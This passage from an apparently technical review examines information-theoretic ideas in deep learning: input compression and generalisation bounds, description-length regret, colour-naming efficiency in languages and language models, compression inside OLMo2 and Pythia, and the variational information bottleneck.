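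Recoverability and mutual information can also rank trained and random versions of the same layer in opposite orders. Spiridonov and colleagues built simple statistical models of the patches in four layers of a smaller ResNet, for which they could calculate both quantities exactly. In three of the layers, the trained filters carried less information than random filters at every noise level, for example 206 bits against 261. But in two of those three, the decoder reconstructed the patches better from the trained filters when the noise was low. Reconstruction depends mostly on the directions in which the patches vary a lot, while mutual information also counts the many directions in which they vary only a little.

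## Can a short description guarantee success on new data?

A guarantee about new data has to limit the generalisation gap, which here is the difference between a network's error on its m training examples and its error on new ones. A network can compress by keeping few bits about each input it processes, which makes I(X;Z) small, or by keeping few bits about the training set S in its trained weights W, which makes I(S;W) small. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) calls these "compressed input" and "compressed model". A network can easily have one without the other. For example, one that outputs a single bit per picture compresses its input drastically, but its weights may still hold a record of every picture in the training set.

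### Counting the possible labellings

The case for compressing the input starts from a standard result about generalization. If a rule is fixed in advance, its error on the training set is an unbiased estimate of its error on new data. A learner that picks the best of many rules may pick one that did well by chance, and this becomes more likely as the number of rules grows. For k rules and m independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error on new data exceeds its training error by at most √((ln k + ln(1/δ))/2m).

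Suppose the rules sort inputs into two classes. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to classify the eight objects from earlier, but only 2² = 4 if an encoder has merged them into squares and circles. In general the encoder produces about 2^I(X;Z) groups, by the same count as in rate-distortion theory. The number of ways to label those groups is 2 to the power of that number, and taking the logarithm brings it back down to about 2^I(X;Z). Leaving out constants,

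gap ≲ √(2^I(X;Z) / m).

With 10,000 examples, a representation that keeps 10 bits gives a limit of about 0.32. At 20 bits the limit is about 10, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Removing one bit helps as much as doubling the training set. Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby reached that conclusion in a manuscript included in Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

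*Bounding generalization error with input compression* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2022) tested the full formula on idealised, infinitely wide networks, where I(X;Z) can be reliably bounded. In two experiments, each covering thousands of two-class tasks and settings, the formula should have held at least 95 per cent of the time. It always held on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and about 94 or 95 per cent of the time on satellite photographs. But it held in only 59 per cent of cases in one experiment and 68 per cent in the other on CIFAR-10, and in 45 and 27 per cent on photographs of house numbers. It held more often for the most accurate models, but failures this frequent suggest that something in the argument is wrong.

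One weakness is that the count of groups works only if the inputs are about equally likely. Suppose one input occurs 99 per cent of the time, and about 5 × 10²⁷ others share the remaining 1 per cent equally. The entropy is only 1 bit, so the formula counts only two inputs. Yet a learner that must keep its error below half a per cent may need to see about half of the rare ones. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove a corrected bound for two-class problems with fixed features. The required number of examples grows as 2^(6H(X)/ε), where ε is the acceptable gap. Dividing by ε makes the bound useless for most practical purposes, and their rare-input example shows that no better proof could remove the division.

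### An encoder that memorises

A more serious problem is that the argument assumes the encoder was fixed without using the training data, but training a neural network changes the encoder too.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues describe an encoder that exploits this. It outputs the label of each input in the training set. Suppose it outputs an arbitrary 0 or 1 for every other input. The representation then has at most 1 bit, and it is both sufficient and minimal on the training set. With 10,000 examples, the formula limits the gap to about 1.4 percentage points. If the classes are equally common, the actual gap is about 50 points, because the network is always right on the training set but right only about half the time on other inputs.

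The count of labellings was wrong because it included only the ways to label two given groups. A learner that also chooses the groups can produce any labelling of the original inputs, so merging them does not reduce the number of possible labellings. *The Inductive Bottleneck* (Awadhiya, 2025) still uses the formula to explain why image transformers compress in their middle layers, but does not require the encoder to be independent of the training data.

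### Charging for the encoder

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the argument in two steps. They began with encoders that really are independent of the training set, such as one that a company trained on public photographs before a customer fits the last layers to private ones. For these encoders they prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

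gap ≲ √((I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / m).

I(X;Z|Y) equals I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), so it counts only the bits that the representation keeps beyond those that predict the target. For the shape bit with the noisy label, it is 0.469. These surplus bits are also no longer in an exponent, so with 20 of them and 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is about 0.05, compared with at least 10 in the earlier formula. However, the hidden factors depend on the problem and must be very large in cases like the one with the rare inputs.

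For an encoder φ that learns from the training set, the bound becomes

gap ≲ √((I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1) / m).

The added term measures how much information the encoder contains about its training set. The memorising encoder contains roughly one bit per example, or 10,000 bits in all, which raises the right-hand side to about 1 and removes the false guarantee.

The theorem assumes independent examples from one unchanging source, which may not hold for an agent entering a new environment. It also assumes a bounded loss and finitely many possible inputs and encoders, as on any digital computer. Kawaguchi and colleagues extend it to continuous inputs by binning the representation and adding a penalty for the error from binning. Wider bins lower the information but raise the penalty, so the choice of bins cannot improve the bound indefinitely.

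A user can apply the bound to whichever layer makes it smallest. Later layers usually keep less information about the input, but the encoder up to that point includes more weights and so depends more on the training set. The bound depends on the sum of these two quantities, so the layer that makes it smallest need not be the most compressed one. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling this information as one way to limit the gap, but not a necessary one.

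### What the weights remember

I(S;W) leads to a bound that ignores the layers altogether. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, prove that

average gap ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W) / m),

with information in nats. The average is over possible training sets, and σ reflects how much the loss varies from example to example. A loss between 0 and 1 allows σ = 1/2. If the weights hold 1,000 bits (693 nats) about 10,000 examples, the average gap is at most 0.19.

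If a dataset had no influence on the weights, their average error on it equals their average error on new data. A gap between the error on S and the error on new data can therefore arise only because the weights depend on the particular examples in S, and mutual information measures how strong that dependence is.

When training involves no randomness, the data determine the weights, so I(S;W) equals the entropy of the weights. This can be infinite, which makes the bound useless. Suppose a learner sorts real numbers into two classes by placing a cut-off at the largest training example of the lower class. The cut-off matches that example to every decimal place, so specifying it takes infinitely many bits, even though such a simple rule hardly overfits. Rounding the weights makes the information finite but may not help much. A million 32-bit weights could hold 32 million bits, and with 10,000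 training examples the bound could be as high as 33.

*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) bounds generalization error using the information that the weights carry about each example separately. The average of 10,000 independent measurements from a bell curve carries infinitely many bits about the whole set, but only roughly 0.00007 bits about any single measurement.

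Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, make the information finite in a different way. They draw m pairs of examples and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. The weights can then reveal at most m bits about the tosses to someone who can see all the pairs. But if every set of tosses leads to different weights, they reveal exactly m bits, and the bound again guarantees nothing.

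Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, therefore measure how much the network's predictions reveal about the tosses. This excludes information stored in weights that do not affect predictions. Their bound followed the measured gap closely, even when the gap was only 1 per cent, for a network with three million parameters trained without randomness on 4,000 examples. They also note that networks can store large parts of their training data and still generalise well, so a high I(S;W) does not prove overfitting.

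### Sending the labels, and the network with them

Jorma Rissanen's *minimum description length* principle, introduced in 1978, is to choose the model that gives the shortest total description of the data. Its simplest form uses a two-part code like the one in algorithmic statistics, which describes the model first and then the data. As Finzi and colleagues note, the same model can be short in one code and very long in another, and this form of the principle does not specify which code to use. For a neural network, someone also has to decide how precisely to record millions of weights.

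A *prequential*, or sequential, code avoids writing down the network's weights. Suppose Alice has a set of labelled images, and Bob has the same images without the labels. They agree on a network, its starting weights and every detail of training. Alice sends the first block of labels without using the network. Both then train identical copies of the network on that block. Alice uses her copy's predictions to encode the next block, and Bob uses his to decode it. Labels that the network predicts confidently and correctly take few bits to send. They then train on both blocks and continue in the same way. At the end Bob has all the labels and can reproduce the trained network without having received its weights.

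Suppose there are 1,000 labels from ten classes. The first 100 cost log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits each, the next 300 cost 2 bits each, and the last 600 cost 1 bit each, for a total of 1,532 bits. The final network, with training on all 1,000 behind it, could encode the same labels for 0.1 bits each, or 100 bits. The *regret* is the difference:

regret = (length of the sequential code) − (length of the labels under the final network) = 1,432 bits.

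Alice spent these extra bits because she did not have the final network at the start. Regret is the same area under the loss curve that Finzi and colleagues used to estimate epiplexity, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses it to estimate a model's description length. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the final network's loss on test data, whereas regret can be computed from the training set alone.

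In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues connect these codes to the repaired bottleneck bound. If the weights have finite precision, then

I(φ;S) ≤ H(φ) ≤ H(W) ≤ average length of any code for W.

The encoder can contain at most as much information about the data as its own entropy. The weights determine the encoder, so their entropy is at least as large, and no code for the weights can have an average length below their entropy. A short code for the weights therefore guarantees a small encoder term. A small encoder term does not guarantee a short code, since random starting weights may take millions of bits to write down and contain no information about the data.

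Yang and colleagues then prove that

average regret ≥ H(W | images) − H(W | images, labels).

The right-hand side is the information that the weights carry about the training labels, for someone who already has the images. When training involves no randomness, the second term is zero and the rest is the description length mentioned earlier. The code used for that description is tailored to the weights that this training procedure tends to produce.

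The proof requires the final network to give the training labels at least as much probability as an ideal observer would if they knew the images, the final weights and how training works. This condition fails if the network underfits, or if it memorises so thoroughly that its weights reveal the labels. Nobody can check it directly for a real network. The result is also not very informative when each image has only one possible label, because the images then determine the labels and the right-hand side is zero whatever the network has learned.

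### A guarantee that permits every mistake

To get from regret to a guarantee, Yang and colleagues pool m training examples with n test examples and treat the division between them as random. For training that may involve randomness, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(training error ‖ pooled error) ≤ (1/m) [ln C + 2 × (average regret)/δ + ln(2ξ/δ)].

Here kl is the divergence between two coins whose biases are those error rates, C is the number of ways to choose the m training examples from the pool, and ξ is a known quantity that depends on m and n. Everything is in nats. Lower regret tightens the bound.

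However, the term ln C makes the bound empty. With 15,000 training and 10,000 test images, it contributes 1.12 to the right-hand side. A network that got every training image right and every test image wrong would have a pooled error of 0.4, which makes the left-hand side only 0.51. The inequality therefore allows total failure on the test set even if the regret is zero. The same is true for any m and n, and for the paper's separate bound on training without randomness. The bound fails because ln C accounts for the length needed to specify which images were in the training set. Once a description includes that information, adding "right on these, wrong on the others" takes almost no extra length.

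### Correlations above 0.9

Yang and colleagues trained 540 image networks on CIFAR-10, each on 15,000 images in up to 40 blocks of growing size. They varied the depth, the batch size, the weight decay, the random seed and the choice of images, copying the design of an earlier experiment by Kawaguchi and colleagues so that they could compare results. The table gives each measure's correlation with the generalisation gap. The figures for the first three measures come from Kawaguchi and colleagues.

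| Measure | Gap in loss | Gap in error rate | Gap in loss, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus bits in the representation, I(X;Z\|Y), at the layer where they are fewest | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Information in all the weights, I(S;W) | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Surplus bits plus encoder term, at the layer where the sum is smallest | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Adding the encoder term helps, as the repaired theory predicts, but how much it helps depends on how the surplus bits are measured. When Kawaguchi and colleagues averaged them over all layers, the rank correlation was already 0.85 without the encoder term. Estimates of I(S;W) for large networks are also crude, so its poor results may be due to the estimator.

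On CIFAR-100, regret again had correlations of at least 0.9 with the gap across 99 networks. Three badly underfitted networks had negative regret, which cannot be an upper limit on a description length because a length cannot be negative.

These correlations are not very surprising, because regret and the generalisation gap both subtract training loss from loss on unseen examples. The sequential code adds up the network's losses on labels it has not yet trained on, and regret is this total minus the final training loss. About half of the labels are coded after the network has trained on roughly half of the data, so regret is largely an average of earlier generalisation gaps. It may still be a useful predictor when test data are scarce. To show that description length contributes something, researchers would have to compare regret with the gap measured on a held-back tenth of the training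 images.

All the CIFAR-10 networks also belong to one family, with similar designs and training recipes, and the analysis keeps only those with a training accuracy above 85 per cent. Within such a family, a setting like weight decay can change both regret and the gap without either affecting the other. A high correlation within the family does not show that regret would correctly rank a convolutional network against a transformer, or that a given regret means the same gap on another dataset. It also does not show that lowering regret would improve a network. Regret depends on the whole course of training, so two networks with identical final weights can have different regrets even though they make the same mistakes on new data.

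## Do language models and people compress near the theoretical limit?

A learner may keep few bits about its input and still keep more than it needs. To measure the excess, researchers compare the learner with the bottleneck curve, which they compute from the joint probabilities of input and target. Nobody knows these probabilities for most real problems, but researchers have good estimates for one small part of human language, the names of colours.

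### Colour words in 111 languages

Some languages have one word for both green and blue, while others have a word for each. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) treats a vocabulary as an encoder that compresses what people see into words. Most of the data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. The rest was similar data for American English.

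The input X is the speaker's impression of a chip. Impressions are slightly blurred, so Zaslavsky and colleagues represent each one as a bell-shaped spread of probability around the chip's position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space where distance reflects how different two colours look to people. They based the width of the spread on earlier measurements of how far apart two colours must be for people to distinguish them comfortably. The target Y is the colour the speaker has in mind, drawn from that spread, and Z is the word. I(X;Z) is the complexity of the vocabulary, and I(Z;Y) is the information a listener gains about the colour.

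The calculation also needs to know how often people talk about each colour, which nobody has counted. Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred these frequencies from the naming data with a standard method that assumes as little as possible, and averaged them over languages. They then solved the bottleneck problem for a range of β. Up to β = 1 the best vocabulary has a single word, and more words appear at thresholds as β rises. A language's distance from the limit is

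minimum over β of (1/β) × (the language's bottleneck objective − the lowest possible objective),

which expresses the shortfall in units of accuracy. For languages left out of the frequency estimates, it averaged 0.18. A rival theory that measures complexity by the number of colour terms left an average shortfall of 0.70. The optimal vocabularies also resembled the real ones, even though β was the only thing that varied from one language to another. They reproduce the vagueness of real colour words too, as the same group's *Information-theoretic efficiency and semantic variation* (2018) points out: category boundaries are soft, and large regions of colour space have no consistent name.

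However, being near the limit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because vocabularies unlike any real language in the survey can be near it too. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial vocabularies by picking three to ten colour chips at random and building a category around each. They kept only vocabularies within the human range of complexity, 0.84 to 2.65 bits, or about what two to six sharp, equally common categories would carry. All 800 were close to the limit and tended to be closer than the real languages, though 38 per cent were unlike any of those languages. Vocabularies that divided colours by hue alone did clearly worse, so closeness to the limit does rule out some groupings. But many compact groupings are close to it, and the optimal three-word vocabulary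 differs noticeably from the ones people use.

Carlsson and colleagues also simulated how a vocabulary might get near the limit without anyone minimising the bottleneck objective. Pairs of small neural networks learned colour names from the previous pair, used them in a guessing game, and passed them on. The resulting vocabularies were efficient, fell within the human range and resembled real languages more than the random ones did. When the networks learned names but didn't play the game, the vocabularies tended to be too simple, and about 6 per cent collapsed to a single word. They were often too complex when the networks played the game but didn't inherit names. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues had found that efficiency in such games depends on whether the networks have to use discrete messages.

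### Language models as colour namers

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, used the same curve to test 39 language models. They gave the models each chip's red, green and blue values and asked them to choose an English colour name. Larger models and those with extra training in following instructions tended to come closer to English usage, though a version of Llama 3.3 that was both large and instruction-trained did not.

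A model could do well on this test by copying English. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore gave four of the better models invented words such as "tovo", assigned to colours at random, and described the colours only as "features". Each model labelled all 330 chips based on up to 84 examples, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. Within about four rounds, all four models had moved close to the limit. Gemini 2.0 ended up with vocabularies across the whole human range of complexity, while Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended up with simple ones. Learning many categories from dozens of examples is hard, so the simple vocabularies may reflect a weakness in learning from the prompt.

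Many vocabularies come near the limit, so an additional control matters. Imel and Zaslavsky shifted each finished vocabulary around the colour grid, keeping the shapes of its categories but changing the hues they covered. This made Gemini's vocabularies significantly less efficient and less like human ones, but the results for the other three models were less conclusive.

### Measuring information inside a language model

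These experiments concern the words that a model chooses. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, examine its internal representations instead, and conclude that training a language model amounts to an optimal lossy compression of its training data. Binning every dimension of every vector would take far too much memory in a large model, so they use a method called soft-entropy estimation. For each layer, it works as follows:

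1. Scale the vector at each token to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Draw 100 random directions and compute the cosine of the angle between the vector and each of them.
3. Convert the 100 cosines into shares that add up to 1, with the nearest directions getting the largest shares.
4. Average the shares over all tokens in the sample, compute the entropy of the result, and divide by log 100 so that the maximum is 1.

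Applying the last step only to the vectors for a particular input x gives H(Z|X=x). I(X;Z) is the overall entropy minus the average of H(Z|X=x) over inputs. Conklin and colleagues then average over layers.

Suppose there were only four directions and two equally common tokens. Every vector for the first token has shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and every vector for the second has 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. The entropy for each token alone is 0.68, so the estimate of I(X;Z) is 0.18. The true value is 0.5 on this scale, because the vectors identify the token perfectly. The estimate is lower because the soft shares blur the two tokens, much as added noise would.

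Language models also pose a problem that small image classifiers do not. The input is all the preceding text, up to 512 tokens here, and a passage of that length hardly ever occurs twice. Conklin and colleagues therefore let X be only the last one, two, three or four tokens, and Y the same number of tokens that follow. Y can include more than the next token because later predictions also draw on the current representation, so errors in them help to shape it during training. They call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity, and define

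optimality = I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z).

### Expansion, then compression

OLMo2 is a family of open language models whose developers published copies saved during training. Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text through these copies. In the version with 7 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, expressivity rose first. Then, as the prediction error began to level off, complexity fell and the ratio moved towards 1. During this second period, expressivity held steady with single tokens as X and Y, but both expressivity and complexity fell with three or four tokens. The pattern also appeared with 50 directions instead of 100, and with two other collections of text.

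The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the expansion but then oscillated and slowly drifted away from a ratio of 1. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity.

Other families make the role of size less clear. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, resembled the smallest OLMo2. But in the Pythia family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Pythia's developers trained the models on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2. Conklin and colleagues argue that the smaller Pythia had less to compress and that the larger one had not trained long enough. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results, and too few models have public checkpoints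 from during training to test it properly.

The soft-entropy estimate avoids one problem from the earlier dispute over compression phases, because lengthening every vector cannot change it. But the estimate can still fall when no information is lost. Adding the same large vector to every representation would make them all point in nearly the same direction and lower the estimate, although a later layer could subtract that vector and recover every detail.

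### Is the compression optimal?

The ratio compares each model with the diagonal line I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z), not with the bottleneck curve. For the noisy shape label, the curve runs below the diagonal, and the optimal encoders in the earlier table have ratios from 0.531 to 0.633. The encoder that sometimes leaves a blank also has a ratio of 0.531 but isn't optimal, so we can't determine from the ratio whether an encoder is on the curve.

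Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the diagonal is looser than the true limit. They tried to compute the curve from 300,000 sentences, but the algorithm stopped converging for vocabularies above about 50,000 tokens. In the largest case they could solve, the curve levelled off at 0.7 on their normalised scale, while no model's token complexity exceeded 0.15. They therefore treat the limit as a straight line in the range that matters. But the curve could level off at 0.7 without following the diagonal up to that point. On their scale, 0.15 is only about 1 bit, measured with a blurred code that could register at most log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits.

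Shortening the context to the current token also means that the diagonal is no longer a limit. The data processing inequality guarantees that I(Y;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Z) only if X includes everything that Z depends on, and Z still depends on the whole preceding passage. A layer that discarded information about the current token but still predicted the next one well would have a ratio far above 1.

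The sample becomes too small as sequences get longer. If every four-token sequence occurred only once, each value of X would correspond to a single vector, and so would each value of Y. The two estimates would then be equal and the ratio would be exactly 1, even for an untrained network. Conklin and colleagues warn that their four-token estimates are noisy, and some do cross the diagonal. They report that the estimates for one to three tokens stabilize by about 5,000 samples, and they use three-token sequences to compare model sizes. Still, many three-token sequences are rare, so some of the apparent optimality at that length may come from the same effect.

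Input and target also come from the same text. The three tokens that follow one position are the three that precede another, so it is hard for a network to compress the input and keep the target. Conklin and colleagues use this overlap to explain why both quantities fall when they use longer sequences. The overlap also makes the language results less like the original theory, in which a network discards pixels and keeps a label.

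They claim only to compare models on the same sample, not to measure a model's true entropy, and that is reasonable. Token complexity drops in the two larger OLMo2 models while expressivity stays roughly the same, and this finding does not depend on where the limit lies. It is good evidence that these models group their representations more tightly as they train, but it does not show that the result is optimal.

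### Compression and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues next compared 47 open models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They also measured preference information, the amount of information a representation contains about whether human raters preferred or rejected the response it came from. The table gives rank correlations, with single tokens as X and Y.

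| Measure | Average benchmark score | Instruction following alone |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, I(X;Z) | −0.38 | – |
| Expressivity, I(Y;Z) | 0.08 (not significant) | – |
| Ratio of expressivity to complexity | 0.52 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Preference information | 0.76 | 0.39 |

The ratio comes from ordinary web text, without any benchmark questions. Models that devoted a smaller share of their representations to the current token, and a larger share to the few tokens before it, also tended to score higher. Better models seem to keep more information about context, which complicates the idea that they simply keep less.

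Preference information was the best predictor, but the preferred responses in the data were often more relevant or correct as well as more pleasing. A model that can tell a correct answer from a wrong one should do well on benchmarks for that reason alone.

These results are all correlations among finished models, which differ in their training data, training methods and age. Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations that adjust for parameter count, but this doesn't account for the other differences. They suggest using the ratio to decide when to stop training or which saved copy of a model to keep, but have not yet tried either.

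### Human categories on a model's map

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) argue that language models compress efficiently while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning. This seems to contradict the work on colour. Their data come from three classic psychology studies of the 1970s, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. People in those studies also rated how typical each item was of its category. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a bat is.

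Shani and colleagues took the vectors for these items from more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and grouped them with k-means, a standard algorithm that looks for the clusters with the smallest average squared distance between each point and the centre of its cluster. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories, the models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60. For vectors taken before the model processes any context, Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45, but most of the scores they list for individual models are below 0.15.

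The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues compared the human ratings with the cosine similarity between the vectors for an item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird". For most models the correlation was below 0.2. Word2Vec, a much older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.35 to 0.44. The layers that separated categories best were usually worse at typicality. This suggests that models lose some of the differences in typicality that people perceive within a category, though a model could also store them in a form that cosine similarity does not detect.

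To compare efficiency, Shani and colleagues scored each grouping C by

I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from an item's vector to the centre of its group),

with β = 1. Lower scores are better, and the clusters from every model scored lower than the human categories.

The comparison is lopsided because it measures distance between the model's vectors, and k-means chooses its clusters to minimize that distance. Suppose a model places four items at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. K-means pairs 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, for an average squared distance of 0.25. Someone who pairs 0 with 10 and 1 with 11, for reasons the model's line does not reflect, gets 25. Both groupings carry 1 bit, so adding the average squared distance gives scores of 1.25 and 26. The person's score is higher because they grouped the items by a different kind of likeness from the one the score measures, not because they compressed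 badly.

Zaslavsky and colleagues judged colour words by distances in human perception and found people close to the theoretical limit. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) also reports near-optimal trade-offs for the names of containers. The two lines of research are compatible because people's categories can be efficient for what people perceive and talk about, but inefficient as a summary of a language model's vectors.

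Shani and colleagues interpret the higher human scores as a trade-off for flexible generalisation and causal reasoning. People do use categories in such ways. For example, knowing that something is furniture helps them decide where to put it, and a chair and a lamp can belong together for that purpose even if their vectors are far apart. But the score has no target Y to represent these uses, so it cannot show whether human categories serve them well. Shani and colleagues describe their measures as a proxy that leaves out much of human abstraction and reasoning.

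They also checked whether models that compress more efficiently by their measure are more capable. Across 13 models, the correlation between the score and results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.20, which was not significant (p = 0.51). With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.39, so the data are consistent with a fairly strong advantage for compact categories, a modest disadvantage, or no relation.

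## How can a network be trained to drop irrelevant detail?

Ordinary training doesn't penalise a network for keeping information, so a designer who wants compression has to add a penalty. The information bottleneck is the obvious candidate. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can't optimise the bottleneck objective for photographs, because the algorithm needs the joint probability of every input and label.

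Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, also fails because it needs an objective that changes smoothly with the weights. Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that the information bottleneck objective never does this in a network without randomness. I(X;Z) can be infinite or constant, the same problem that undermined the information-plane plots. Where I(X;Z) is finite, the objective stays flat until two inputs merge or separate and then jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

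### A bound on each term

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* by making the encoder noisy and replacing each information term with a bound.

The first term is I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). Computing H(Y|Z) requires the true forecast p(y|z), which depends on the encoder and on all the data. A second network, the decoder, supplies an approximate forecast q(y|z) instead. A wrong forecast can only raise the average penalty, so

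I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − average of log₂ (1/q(y|z)).

H(Y) is fixed, so training raises this bound by reducing the decoder's prediction error, which is the usual loss for a classifier.

The other term, I(X;Z), is the average divergence of p(z|x) from p(z). Computing p(z) means averaging the encoder over every possible input. Alemi and colleagues replace it with a fixed distribution r(z), known as the prior. The average divergence then becomes

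average of D(p(z|x)‖r(z)) = I(X;Z) + D(p(z)‖r(z)) ≥ I(X;Z).

Putting the two bounds together gives the loss

average of D(p(z|x)‖r(z)) + β × (average of log₂ (1/q(y|z))).

Apart from the constant βH(Y), this is an upper bound on the bottleneck objective. Alemi and colleagues also use the symbol β, but they multiply the divergence by it, as *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) points out. Their β is therefore 1/β in the notation used here, and their setting of 0.001 corresponds to β = 1,000.

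The encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each unit, and the unit's value is z = μ + σε, where ε is a random draw from a standard bell curve. The draw doesn't depend on the weights, so gradients can pass through μ and σ.

### What one unit pays

The prior r(z) is a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. The penalty for one unit, in bits, is then

(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / (2 ln 2).

Suppose squares and circles are equally common, the unit encodes shape as μ = 1 for squares and μ = −1 for circles, and the decoder uses only the sign.

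| Mean μ | Spread σ | Penalty (bits) | Wrong shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| ±1 | 1 | 0.72 | 15.9% |
| ±1 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 2.3% |
| ±1 | 0.1 | 3.33 | Almost never |

A unit that ignores the input costs nothing. Once the spread is small, halving it again costs about one more bit.

In the last row, the unit conveys one bit about the input, but the penalty is 3.33 bits. The other 2.33 bits are D(p(z)‖r(z)), which penalises outputs for clustering at two values instead of following the bell curve. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* describes this gap as uncontrolled regularisation and cites evidence that it can dominate performance. It is therefore hard to attribute the method's gains to compression alone. A later variant by Fischer, which *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* describes, drops the fixed bell curve and penalises only the surplus bits, I(X;Z|Y).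 It did better than the original in Fischer's experiments.

The gains were modest. On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues cut the error rate from 1.38 to 1.13 per cent. Results were best when the penalty was roughly 10 to 100 bits per image. When β fell below about 100, the representation held less than the 3.32 bits needed to tell ten digits apart, and the error rate rose sharply.

A network that classified 80.4 per cent of ImageNet images correctly still reached 80.12 per cent when a penalty on retained information compressed its output to about 45 bits per image. Without the penalty, the representation kept over 10,000 bits and accuracy was 78.87 per cent. In another test, 30 images were altered so that they would be classified as soccer balls. This always worked on the networks without the penalty but failed 13 times on the compressed one, which usually still gave some other wrong answer in those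 cases.

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) apply a similar penalty to networks that first predict human-readable concepts and then use them to choose a label. Their results are mixed, although they describe the improvements as consistent. Accuracy rose in all 14 comparisons on a set of bird photographs, but on a set of animal photographs it rose in six, fell in seven and stayed the same in one.

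### A price or a cap

The variational penalty is a soft limit, since the encoder can keep another bit if that improves the forecast enough. A hard limit caps the number of bits, however much more bits would improve the forecast. It also works when the penalty's weight, β, gives little control over how many bits the encoder keeps, which Kolchinsky and colleagues found happens when labels have no noise.

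The simplest way to limit the information a network keeps about its input is to use a layer with few units. This alone doesn't limit the number of bits, because a single noise-free unit can take a different value for every input. When Alemi and colleagues reduced a layer of noisy units from 256 to two, the network classified digits less accurately and the gap between its performance on training and test data grew.

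Discrete codes limit how much information a layer can transmit. *Codebook Features* (2023) restricts a layer's output to codes selected from a learned set of 10,000. One code can transmit at most 14 bits and 100 codes at most 804, compared with 16,384 bits for a layer of 1,024 16-bit numbers. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (2022) combines discrete codes with a penalty on information by training the network to select among codebooks of different sizes and penalizing larger ones more.

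Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in 8 Tokens*, set a much tighter cap for robot navigation. They compressed each camera image into eight 16-bit tokens, or 128 bits in all, where a standard system uses 784 tokens. Planning a route took 4.8 seconds instead of 179. The error in the planned path rose by 9 per cent on one dataset and 31 per cent on another.

A cap limits how many bits a network can keep, but it doesn't determine which ones. Kim and colleagues built their tokens on a frozen vision network that already discarded much of the texture and lighting. When they also trained that network to reconstruct images better, the path error with 16 tokens rose from 1.33 to 1.47, even though the cap was the same. They suspect the tokens had lost information about objects and layout.

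### What an agent's representation has to predict

An agent needs a representation that predicts more than immediate reward. In the two rooms described earlier, the agent can earn an immediate reward only from the squares next to a door. A representation that predicts only that reward can merge the other four squares, and an agent in the middle of a room then can't tell which way to go.

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, examined three popular objectives that extend further into the future. They call an objective sufficient if every representation that maximises it preserves the optimal action values. In the table, Z is the current representation, A the action and Z′ a later representation.

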